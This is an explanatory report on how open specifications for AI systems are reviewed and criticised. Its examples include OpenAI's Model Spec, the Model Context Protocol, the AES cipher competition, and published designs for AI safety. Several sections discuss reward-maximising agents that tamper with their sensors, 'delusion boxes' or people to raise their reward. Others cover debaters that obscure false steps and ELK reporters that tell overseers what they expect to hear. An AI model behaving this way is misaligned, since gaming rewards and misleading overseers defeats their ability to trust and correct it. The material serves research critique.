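# Public comment and peer critique of open specifications for AI systems

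## What is an open specification for an AI system, and how is it reviewed?

A specification is a document that states what a system must, should or may do, in enough detail that someone can check the system against it. An open specification is one that anyone may read and criticise. AI companies, standards groups, governments and academic researchers all publish specifications for AI systems, and outsiders respond in two overlapping ways. Public comment is criticism or suggestions that the publisher of a draft invites from anyone, often by a deadline. Peer critique comes from people with relevant expertise, invited or not. Publishers sometimes change the text afterwards, but it is usually harder to tell whether the criticism caused a change than whether the text changed.

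An instruction like "be honest" names a value but is hard to check, because two careful readers can apply it to the same reply and disagree. When they do, the text is underspecified. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "be honest" as its example of a good value that falls short of a decision procedure. It also offers a test in which one reader writes an answer to a realistic request, and a second reader should be able to recognise that answer as clearly inside or outside the rules. If a critic finds a case where the two readers disagree, the publisher can fix the text.

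### Four kinds of specification

A behaviour specification states how an AI model should respond and act. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. OpenAI describes its text as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants but not the training recipe for producing it. OpenAI also writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do now, so a gap between text and model can mean that the model is faulty or only that it has not yet caught up. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, values these documents because they let people compare what a model does with what its designers intended. But he calls how much effort developers put into making their models comply "a major unknown". If a reviewer persuades a developer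 to change the text, the developer still has to train the model to match it.

A software protocol fixes the messages and rules by which programs interact. (The word "protocol" also covers rules for people in a procedure, such as those who hold and release an encryption key.) One example is the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI applications call on outside tools and data. Checking it is far more mechanical. The protocol's *SEP Guidelines* block a change in observable behaviour until someone supplies a file that maps every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a check or a documented exclusion.

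Other specifications are technical descriptions of systems that a company or laboratory plans to deploy. In 2021, Apple published one for a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. Reviewers can object before such a system reaches users, though they often have little or no working software to test their objections on. Finally, a code of practice sets out how developers should conduct themselves. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), for example, includes measures for assessing and reducing severe risks from companies' most capable models. Anyone checking compliance has to look mainly at the company's tests, records and decisions.

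### Reading, commenting and editing

A specification may be called open even if outsiders can only read it. For example, OpenAI publishes the specification for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models, with a notice that it will not merge changes that outsiders propose. A publisher who invites comment also undertakes to receive criticism, though not necessarily to answer it. A publisher who lets outsiders edit allows them to submit replacement wording, which the publisher must accept or decline.

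OpenAI dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain when it released a new version in 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), and put the source on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss files. Anyone may now copy the Model Spec, rewrite it and use the result for a different model, but outsiders still have no say over the version that governs ChatGPT. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to that version, and staff from a range of departments approve it.

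### Where open review comes from

The most informal model came from internet engineers. In April 1969 a small group designing software for an early computer network began to circulate numbered notes called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Network Working Group's *Documentation conventions*, the third in the series, says that the group "seems to consist of" five people, lets anybody at any site write a note, and asks for notes that are "timely rather than polished". Flanagan (2019), in *Fifty Years of RFCs*, confirms that the early notes were actual requests for comments, meant to start conversations rather than record a standard. The same history describes how the process became more formal, moving from handwritten notes to guidance for authors, then to an official editor, Jon Postel, and later to a team of five to seven. By 2019 the series had passed 8,500 documents.

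The comment deadline and something like a duty to reply come from government rulemaking. In notice-and-comment rulemaking under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish notice of a proposed rule, take comments from anyone interested, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments.

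Distrust led cryptographers to open review. Smid (2021), who ran the relevant work at NIST, the US government's standards institute, recounts this history in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, starting with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, a cipher that scrambles data with a 56-bit secret key. A workshop that year concluded that 48 bits would have been unacceptable, 56 was acceptable and 64 would have been better, but the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman challenged the choice for years. Because the government had published the cipher, people could eventually test whether the key was long enough. In 1997, thousands of computers working together in a contest sponsored by RSA Laboratories recovered a DES key in 96 days by trying one key after another. The following year, a purpose-built machine took 56 hours.

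The next government cipher, SKIPJACK, allowed no such experiment because its design was classified. The US government announced it in 1993. The cipher was to sit inside a tamper-resistant chip, with a "key escrow" arrangement that would let government agents with a court order recover the plain text of a message. Academics immediately objected that they could not examine the cipher. The government then picked five experts to study it, and in their interim report they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid says few people changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered a security failure in the escrow protocol, and Smid wonders whether a larger community of designers would have avoided it.

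Nobody has a general proof that a practical cipher is secure, so confidence in one rests on a history of failed attacks. That history counts only if many capable people had the chance to attack the cipher and a reason to publish when they succeeded. A secret cipher has almost no such history, which helps explain the distrust. Five reviewers add a little to it, but everyone else must take their word about a design that outsiders cannot see. The government that vouched for this cipher also wanted a way to read the messages, which made its assurance less credible. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, it struck cryptographers as a strong cipher for its key length, but until then secrecy had kept outsiders from finding out whether it was weak.

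NIST ran an open competition to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It announced the competition in January 1997, received 15 complete entries from ten countries, discussed them at three public conferences, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers. NIST used outsiders' attacks in comparing the entries. Ciphers of this kind repeat a scrambling step for a number of rounds, and the "security margin" compared the number of rounds in the design with the largest number that anyone had successfully attacked.

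Even so, NIST might have had to mark down a candidate without telling the public why. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was advising on the candidates and could have reported a classified weakness in one of them. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good answer, but the situation did not arise.

### The channels, and who decides in each

A feedback form takes the least effort for critics to use, but it also leaves the least public record. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave the general public two weeks to comment on the first draft and promised to share "our response to feedback" over the following year. DeepLearning.AI's article *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* noted at the time that OpenAI had not said whether or how it would incorporate the comments. Anyone can fill in such a form, but staff decide what to do with the submissions,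 and outsiders cannot learn what other people asked for unless the publisher releases the submissions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Who exactly created the Model Spec, and why is there no transparency?*, a user asked how anyone could challenge decisions without knowing who was responsible for them. Someone replied with the address of the feedback form but agreed that naming the authors would be an improvement.

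A public issue tracker is a list of reported problems that everyone can see. Critics can often attach a proposed edit, called a pull request, which the maintainers may merge into the text. The Model Context Protocol shows how elaborate this process can become. In its first governance post (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the project opened the process to "anyone", promised public meeting notes and gave its lead maintainers the final decision. In a second post (Model Context Protocol, 2025), it moved proposals from discussion threads to files kept alongside the specification, each with its own version history.

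The current guidelines are stricter. Before formal review, a proposal needs a sponsor, which must be a working group or, in exceptional cases, the core maintainers. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant. It also needs a working prototype. An author from outside the project's GitHub organisation cannot open the pull request and has to ask a group leader or the sponsor to open it in the author's name. The core maintainers meet every two weeks and accept, reject or return proposals with written feedback. The author of a rejected proposal may revise it or write a competing one. This process leaves unusually good evidence, since the template includes the alternatives authors considered and the objections people raised, and the file history dates every change of wording. However, a critic with a sound objection but no prototype gets less far by this route than the word "anyone"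 implies.

The publisher of a formal draft fixes the text, sets a deadline, collects comments and then makes a decision. For example, IETF's *Call for Comment* (2019) shows that the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior Internet engineers, opened a draft history of the RFCs to comment from 10 July to 7 August 2019. IETF's *draft-flanagan-fiftyyears-00* gives this four-week period as the normal minimum. Anyone could comment, and the Board would then judge whether the text was ready or needed another round. NIST allowed 90 days for comments on its draft encryption standard. During the earlier competition, it had counted every paper that researchers proposed for its third conference as an official comment.

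Some publishers end the review by publishing a disposition of comments, which records what they did with each comment or group of comments, and why. Commenters can look up their objection and see whether the publisher accepted, refused or misunderstood it. If a publisher sets a deadline but publishes no disposition, commenters have only the comments and the final text, and must guess how the publisher handled their objections.

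In a survey panel, the publisher chooses the participants and most of the questions. Before the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, each of whom reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The method reaches people who would never write to a company unprompted. It also gives the organisers a lot of power, because they frame the questions and interpret the answers, and outsiders usually see only a summary. OpenAI said the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

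A contest rewards either the best design, as NIST's did, or the best attack, as RSA Laboratories' did. Anyone who meets the entry conditions may take part (NIST set aside six of its 21 submissions as incomplete), and the organiser picks the winner under rules announced beforehand. The reward need not be money. NIST had no funds for outside research and instead offered the honour of selection and interesting topics for other people's papers and dissertations. A contest can leave a detailed record of entries, published attacks and reports on why candidates were eliminated.

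Finally, people publish unsolicited essays and papers. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through the February 2025 version and compared it with the suggestions he had made about the first. Anyone can publish an essay like this without permission, at any length and with a public date, but nobody has to read it. OpenAI counts "public critiques" among the sources of its changes, but an essayist generally can't tell whether a particular argument reached the people who revise the text.

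### Grades of evidence for influence

These channels leave such different records that claims about influence need grading. A change is credited if the publisher's own record links it to a particular criticism or consultation. It is traceable if it matches an earlier public criticism in wording and timing but the publisher does not credit that criticism. It is claimed if the publisher attributes it to feedback without saying which feedback. The changes in OpenAI's February 2025 announcement are clearly of this last kind. OpenAI described updates "based on external feedback" and said that early insights from the pilot studies "directly informed some modifications", but identified neither the feedback nor the modifications.

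A changelog, the list of what changed between two versions, does not by itself show whether anyone asked for the changes. The entry for 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer principles for conversations with teenagers, guidance on false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but gives no indication of who, if anyone, asked for them.

Changes that seem traceable to a public comment are the ones most likely to mislead readers about their cause. Suppose a company publishes rules for an AI travel agent, and version 1 lets the agent cancel a booking whenever the customer asks. In March, a reader posts an essay arguing that the agent should ask for confirmation first, because one careless sentence could make somebody lose a flight. Version 2 appears in May with a confirmation rule, and both its wording and its timing fit the essay. But a customer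 had already lost a flight this way in February, and, unknown to the reader, an engineer had drafted the rule that same week. The essay did not lead to the rule, though the lost flight may have prompted both if the reader had heard about it before writing.

The problem gets worse as the number of comments grows. If readers send in 200 different suggestions and 20 of them match changes the staff had already planned, a company that reads no comments will still publish 20 changes that match earlier suggestions.

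At the encryption contest's second conference, in Rome in 1999, NIST asked attendees which of the 15 candidates should go forward. Rijndael got 77 votes for and one against, and the five most popular ciphers were the ones NIST later named as finalists. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, though, and its staff had read the same published attacks and speed tests as the voters. Two groups that look at the same evidence will often agree without either persuading the other, so the match doesn't show that the vote decided the outcome.

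The case that a criticism changed a specification is stronger when an unusual phrase appears first in the criticism and then in the specification, or when a publisher that had defended the old wording suddenly reverses its position. Both are hard to explain by coincidence. A dated internal draft would be better evidence than either, but companies rarely release those. Influence can also go unnoticed, since a private email can change a rule and leave no public trace, so a lack of evidence for influence is only weak evidence that there was none.

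A publisher's credit to commenters is stronger evidence, but it is still testimony from a party that may want to look responsive. The AES key sizes are about the best example of such evidence. In January 1997, NIST first asked only for a key length that users could increase as needed. Participants at a public workshop in April said that 128 and 256 bits should be mandatory, and NIST's call for entries in September required 128, 192 and 256. Smid credits the workshop and calls the result very significant because it meant that the government had not picked the key size by itself. The match is imperfect, however, because his list of what the workshop asked for does not include the 192-bit size.

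He also records that at the last conference, representatives of four of the five finalist teams named Rijndael as the rival they would favour, provided its designers extended it to at least 18 rounds. Vincent Rijmen, one of those designers, saw no need for the change, the meeting reached no consensus, and NIST left the number of rounds unchanged.

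## Has peer critique changed research designs for safe AI?

Designs for safe AI that exist only on paper are harder to review than the ciphers in the AES competition. Critics of the ciphers could run them and try to break them, but a critic of a safe AI design has to argue that a machine nobody has built would go wrong. There is usually no deadline or committee, and the author alone decides whether an objection deserves a change, so it is hard to establish whether critique influenced a design. But some of these arguments took place in dated public messages and papers, which show fairly well who changed what, and sometimes why.

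### Creating Friendly AI and Hibbard's critique

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit people. He had first circulated an "open commentary" version on a mailing list, asking readers to check a list of frequent questions before commenting in case he had already considered their point (Yudkowsky, 2001). The official version followed on 15 June, and in its preface he again asked academics and futurists for comments (Yudkowsky, 2001). The book was the background to the institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a short set of recommendations for developers.

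People judge what is friendly using many mental processes that they can't easily write down. Yudkowsky hoped an AI could come to understand these processes fully, and he did not want to give it a list of commandments instead. He also wanted it to be sensitive to what its programmers had intended, so that it would not blindly follow their definition of friendliness if they got it wrong.

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted his four-point *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists (Hibbard, 2003). He complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for them, a problem this report calls underspecification. He thought this was dangerous because the wealthy organisations that would own the largest AIs could define the words to suit themselves. He also noted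 that the book's definition of friendliness required the AI to analyse the minds of most humans and sort their contents into layers. Only a superintelligence could do that, and the book left "programmers" to choose the values that would guide the machine until then.

Hibbard also wanted a public movement for regulation and a government agency to monitor AI development, while the institute expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable. He thought the book's model of intelligence, based on Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs by the rules of probability), left out too much about learning from experience.

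Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day and conceded that his book, CFAI, left terms undefined: "Yes, I know. CFAI is confessedly incomplete." A finished theory, he wrote, would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the sensory information reaching the AI, and computations it can perform. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI. He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that nobody yet knew how to make an AI hold any chosen set of values, so people who fought over which values to give it were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

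This reflected a disagreement about where the danger comes from. Hibbard feared capable builders with selfish aims, while Yudkowsky feared well-meaning builders who did not understand what they were building. Someone who holds the second view won't expect enforceable rules to help much. Yudkowsky said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them.

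A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced the definition of friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He called the essay an update to the part of the theory that describes the objective, and left the technical side for elsewhere. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and should act only where those wishes agree.

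Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close", although he could see the foundations of the new model in that earlier work. He said he might also scrap the new model entirely in 2005. By June 2006 he was telling Hibbard that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* at all.

Most likely, Hibbard and Yudkowsky saw the same gap independently, and Hibbard's message at most added some pressure to fill it. The revision does fit Hibbard's criticism in content and timing. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, wrote that the newer theory had eliminated the reliance on undefined terms, though it still discounted politics and still did not say what values would guide the AI as it developed. But Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that he already knew about the gap and was working on it. In the 2004 essay,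 he answers questions from four named correspondents, none of whom is Hibbard. He credits Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora* for the idea of building on people's volition.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard's own design drew the more famous objection. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as the source of their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. This is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns whatever behaviour brings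 it the most reward.

Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died. He thought a mother's love for each of her children was a better model than any single number. Hibbard (2003) added that simple starting values would grow richer with learning, as a baby's attachment to warmth, milk and smiles grows into love for its mother.

Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy the measure of happiness without making people happy. In the 2004 essay, without naming anyone, he imagined an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later he circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which he quoted Hibbard's column. He told a possibly apocryphal story alongside it, about a neural network that the US Army trained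 to spot tanks but that learned to spot cloudy days instead.

Hibbard (2006) replied on 5 June with three objections. He said that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that a machine intelligent enough to rule a galaxy would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. He also said that he had changed the design in 2004, so Yudkowsky was criticizing an old version.

The next day Yudkowsky (2006) explained how the failure would happen. While the AI is young it cannot make billions of tiny faces, so its trainers never get to mark one as "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the vast number of faces its recogniser accepts as smiles. Greater intelligence does not help, because the AI "is the code" and doesn't hand the code back when the code produces something its programmers would call stupid.

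Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the hard-wired design. A superintelligence could surely tell a doll from a person, as Hibbard said. But its reward would come from a recogniser that engineers had fixed earlier, and nothing in the 2001 column makes the machine act on its own better knowledge rather than the recogniser's output.

Hibbard's complaint about the old version is fairer. In the 2004 design he quoted, the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce that learning. Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference", which is understandable, since a machine rewarded for agreement has an incentive to manufacture it. But Hibbard had asked him to address the current proposal, and Yudkowsky mostly kept defending the quotation. He explained that he had wanted a passage from a peer-reviewed journal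 because people don't expect emails written in half an hour to meet that standard. He did offer to link to Hibbard's response in a footnote.

On 7 June Hibbard (2006) repudiated the hard-wired recogniser because people might evolve into other physical forms that the machine would still need to recognise, but he kept long-term human happiness as the reward. He conceded nothing about smiley faces. He asked for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must fail, or at least a counterexample to a strong version of his design. In that version the machine would read emotions as accurately as any human, and would count a dead person as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

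Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the general demonstration in 2011. They described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that a reinforcement learner would choose to use it. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step and the agent can earn 0.8 on average without the box. If it believes with probability P that the box exists, trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even assuming a perfect score if there is no box. Trying the box is therefore better once P passes about 0.83, and exploration can push P arbitrarily close to 1. In the same year, Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learners would alter their surroundings to collect reward whether or not doing so met their designers' goals.

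Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, set out to fix these problems, and named Ring, Orseau and Dewey in the first sentence of the abstract. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and in the agents that Ring and Orseau studied the score depended on what the agent observed. Hibbard split the job into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen. It then scores the state of the world according to that model:

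u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden internal states. The agent scores each z and weights the score by z's probability. Hibbard used his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote, as an everyday example. He cared whether they were happy, judged from his mental picture of the kitchen that they were, and would avoid any delusion that made that picture inaccurate.

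He worked through a toy case in which the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden true-or-false variable. The agent can overwrite its own two sensor readings, which is equivalent to having a delusion box. But the environment has a 1% chance of departing from its regular pattern at each step, so an agent that overwrites its readings will guess less and less accurately. The agent leaves its sensors alone because its own model predicts this decline.

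Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by examples and had no proof for a broad class of agents. He also acknowledged that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to look. Another limit he acknowledged is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore describe things like "John Smith" and "healthy" in a way that the agent can later match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

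In September 2012 Hibbard went further and published a short retraction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012). He admitted that his machine would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that they became easier to satisfy. He cited Dewey's paper and a page in a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. He did not credit Yudkowsky. He still regarded the smiley-face claim as an error and called the argument over it "moot".

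Hibbard credited his change of mind to the later papers, not to his earlier quarrel with Yudkowsky. His distinction has some merit, because a machine that drugs everybody into contentment has recognised happiness correctly, while one that builds smiley faces has not. But both machines maximise the measure at the expense of what the designer wanted. In June 2006, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that Hutter's AIXI would have made a mathematically clear example of a similar problem but needed too much space to introduce. The quarrel may have prepared Hibbard to accept the later papers, but nothing he wrote shows this. He had asked for a general argument in 2006, and he changed his mind after general arguments appeared.

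The new design also drew criticism. A utility function that depends on the modelled world removes one motive for tampering with sensors. It doesn't by itself stop an agent from altering people, because that is a real change in the world. For that problem, Hibbard pointed to another paper from 2012, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. He kept the model-based approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave a counterexample to the broader hope that scoring states of the world is enough. If the function scores states by the reward signal the agent receives, the agent does best in states where a delusion keeps that signal at its maximum. A footnote records Hibbard's private objection that his own functions were different in spirit.

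### AI safety via debate

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued for years partly because neither had a precise statement to attack. The next design, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018 while at OpenAI, included a theorem. *AI Safety via Debate* addresses the problem of supervising an AI on questions too hard for its supervisor. A person asks a question and two AI systems each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. The hope is that a system that lies will lose because its opponent will expose the lie.

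Their theoretical claim comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one written argument can reliably settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

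Debate has extra power because the judge doesn't have to check every case. In a chess-like game, proving that White can force a win means writing out a reply to every possible defence, and the full list may be astronomically long. In a debate, Black's advocate picks the best defence, White's advocate answers it, and the judge follows that single line of play to the end. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether White can force a win.

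The same paper includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, received only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters with access to the whole image chose them. The result is encouraging, but the experiment had no human judge, and the debaters could not make up pixels.

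*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, published in December 2020, describes a serious weakness that Beth Barnes and Christiano found when they tested debate with human players. They had already added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent and catches people who shift their meaning halfway through. But cross-examination only works against dishonest debaters who know which part of their argument is false.

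Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step looks plausible, but one is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who has time to check only one step, chosen at random, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and would need to check 500 different steps for an even chance. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong but still be unable to say which step is false.

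If the honest debater could win by saying "there must be a mistake in there somewhere", a dishonest debater could dismiss a sound argument of 1,000 steps in the same words, and the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart. This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, since a perfect debater would find the false step, but the theorem assumes abilities that no trained system is likely to have.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which drops part of that assumption. In the original analysis, the honest debater might need exponential computation, which multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. The new protocols require the honest debater to use only polynomial computation, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest debater has exponentially more, and the judge checks only a small part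 of the work.

The guarantee assumes that a step-by-step procedure of manageable length leads to the answer, possibly using human judgement at many steps, and that the honest debater can carry it out. In the example, she would run all 1,000 steps herself, notice where her opponent's version differs from hers, and direct the judge to that step. Human judgements also vary from one occasion to the next, so the protocol for procedures that use them requires that small shifts in those judgements do not change the final answer much. If an AI has reached its answer by something closer to intuition, and nobody can write out the procedure, the guarantee doesn't apply.

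*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, addresses the remaining gap, obfuscation. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover may then dispute those estimates, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. The estimator no longer has to find the false step in the 1,000-step argument. It can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the conclusion looks doubtful. A prover that can't identify the false step has trouble showing that any particular estimate is too high or too low.

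By the same arithmetic, if each estimate is 99.99% instead of 99.9%, a difference hardly anyone could defend in argument, the chance that the whole chain holds rises from 37% to about 90%. Because of this weakness, the guarantee needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. Honest provers have to find arguments with that property, and long chains in which every link must hold generally lack it.

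Nobody has shown that the questions people most want answered have stable arguments. The results also do not prove that training will produce debaters who follow the strategies described, or that human judges will be right about the small claims left at the end of a debate.

This is much better evidence of influence than the Hibbard case, because the 2025 paper names the problem and changes the protocol to deal with it. But the critics were hardly outsiders. Christiano helped write both the original design and the objection to it, and Irving worked on all three versions of the protocol.

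### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano next tried to involve strangers in the work. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and in December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may "know" this, in the sense that its internal calculations depend on it, even though the camera images look normal. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully using what the AI knows.

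The report is structured as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, a plausible story in which the training goes as planned but still produces a reporter that misleads people. Even one unlikely failure means the builder has to try again, because ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case.

In the first proposal, for example, the builder trains the reporter on questions that people can already answer, such as whether the diamond is there when nobody has touched the camera. The breaker points out that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. Those answers would match the truth during training and differ from it only when someone tampers with the camera, which is the case that matters.

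In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000 for proposals from anyone. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC grouped the main ideas into families and published counterexamples to them. Proposals in one family would reward the reporter for being useful to another AI, which presumably needs the truth to do its job. The counterexample is that the reporter could tell people what they expect to hear while hiding the useful information in the wording.

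In their account of the results, the organisers said the number and quality of the entries had surprised them, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples they had not seen before. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the organisers said they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The contest did not produce a solution. The overlap with ARC's earlier thinking also makes the contest's influence harder to trace, since an idea that appears in both an entry and ARC's later work may well predate the contest.

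## Why did Apple abandon its published photo-scanning design?

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that it would soon check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. It published papers explaining how the system would work, which let outsiders criticise the design before it reached possibly more than a billion devices. Apple postponed the launch four weeks later and cancelled it in December 2022.

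Apple was trying to address a large problem. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the clearinghouse to which US companies report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), received over 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, 28% more than the year before (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*). Other companies searched for known images by scanning all their customers' photos on their own servers. Apple wanted to find the same images without learning anything about anyone's other photos. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, one of several expert reviews that Apple published, Bellare called action against CSAM laudable and judged that Apple had found a way to take it within that limit.

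### How the matching worked

An ordinary digital fingerprint would change completely whenever someone cropped a photo, shrank it or saved it in black and white, so Apple used a neural network called NeuralHash, whose codes are supposed to stay the same as long as the picture looks the same. Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac. The network represents a picture as 128 numbers, and each of the code's 96 bits records which side of a dividing plane those numbers fall on.

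Child protection organisations would compute codes for the abuse images they held, and Apple would put an encrypted list of the codes on every phone. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the phone would compare each photo with the list without being able to read the result. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a reduced copy of the picture.

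Apple could open the vouchers only if an account had enough matches. The design used threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces. In Apple's example there are 1,000 pieces and a threshold of ten, so any ten pieces rebuild the secret and nine reveal nothing. Each matching photo would in effect give Apple one piece of a key. Below the threshold, Apple's servers could not count an account's matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers. Once an account had enough matches, the servers could open the vouchers for the matching photos and no others. An employee would then look at the reduced copies and, if they showed abuse, disable the account and report it.

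Another expert review, Pinkas's *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, stated on 9 July, almost a month before the announcement, that the design combined well-tested cryptographic techniques. The main objections that followed were instead about the picture codes, the list, and the pressure governments might put on Apple.

### What a threshold of 30 achieves

Apple at first gave no number for the threshold, but claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion per year. It gave the number, 30, in its *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021), published on 13 August. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) described the review as an attempt to address critics' concerns. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with codes from the Center's collection and found three false matches, and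 had found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured in the ordinary photos, and a photo library larger than any customer's.

The threshold would protect people even if the network were much worse than that. Take someone with 10,000 photos and a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, so that about 10 false matches are expected. If the errors are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of 30 or more is

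P(X ≥ 30) = Σ e^(−10) × 10^k / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, … ≈ 2.5 × 10^(−7)

or about 2.5 in 10 million. At Apple's assumed rate of one in a million, the same formula shows that a library would need nearly six million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion.

The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. Suppose the 10,000 photos come in 500 groups of 20 similar pictures, and a false match on one picture means a false match on its whole group. The expected number of false matches is still 10, but now there is about a 9% chance of crossing the threshold, because two falsely matched groups are enough. Real errors would not cluster this neatly, but outsiders could not tell how much they would cluster. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, pointed out that nobody outside Apple knew what was in the 100 million test photos, and that NeuralHash might not treat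 all kinds of picture alike.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on about 200,000 pictures without people and found no two different pictures with the same code. Among the same number of unaltered celebrity portraits, they found 12 false matches. At that rate, a portrait checked against a list of a million others would falsely match about once in 1,700 tries, close to the pessimistic rate in the example. Apple reproduced their results.

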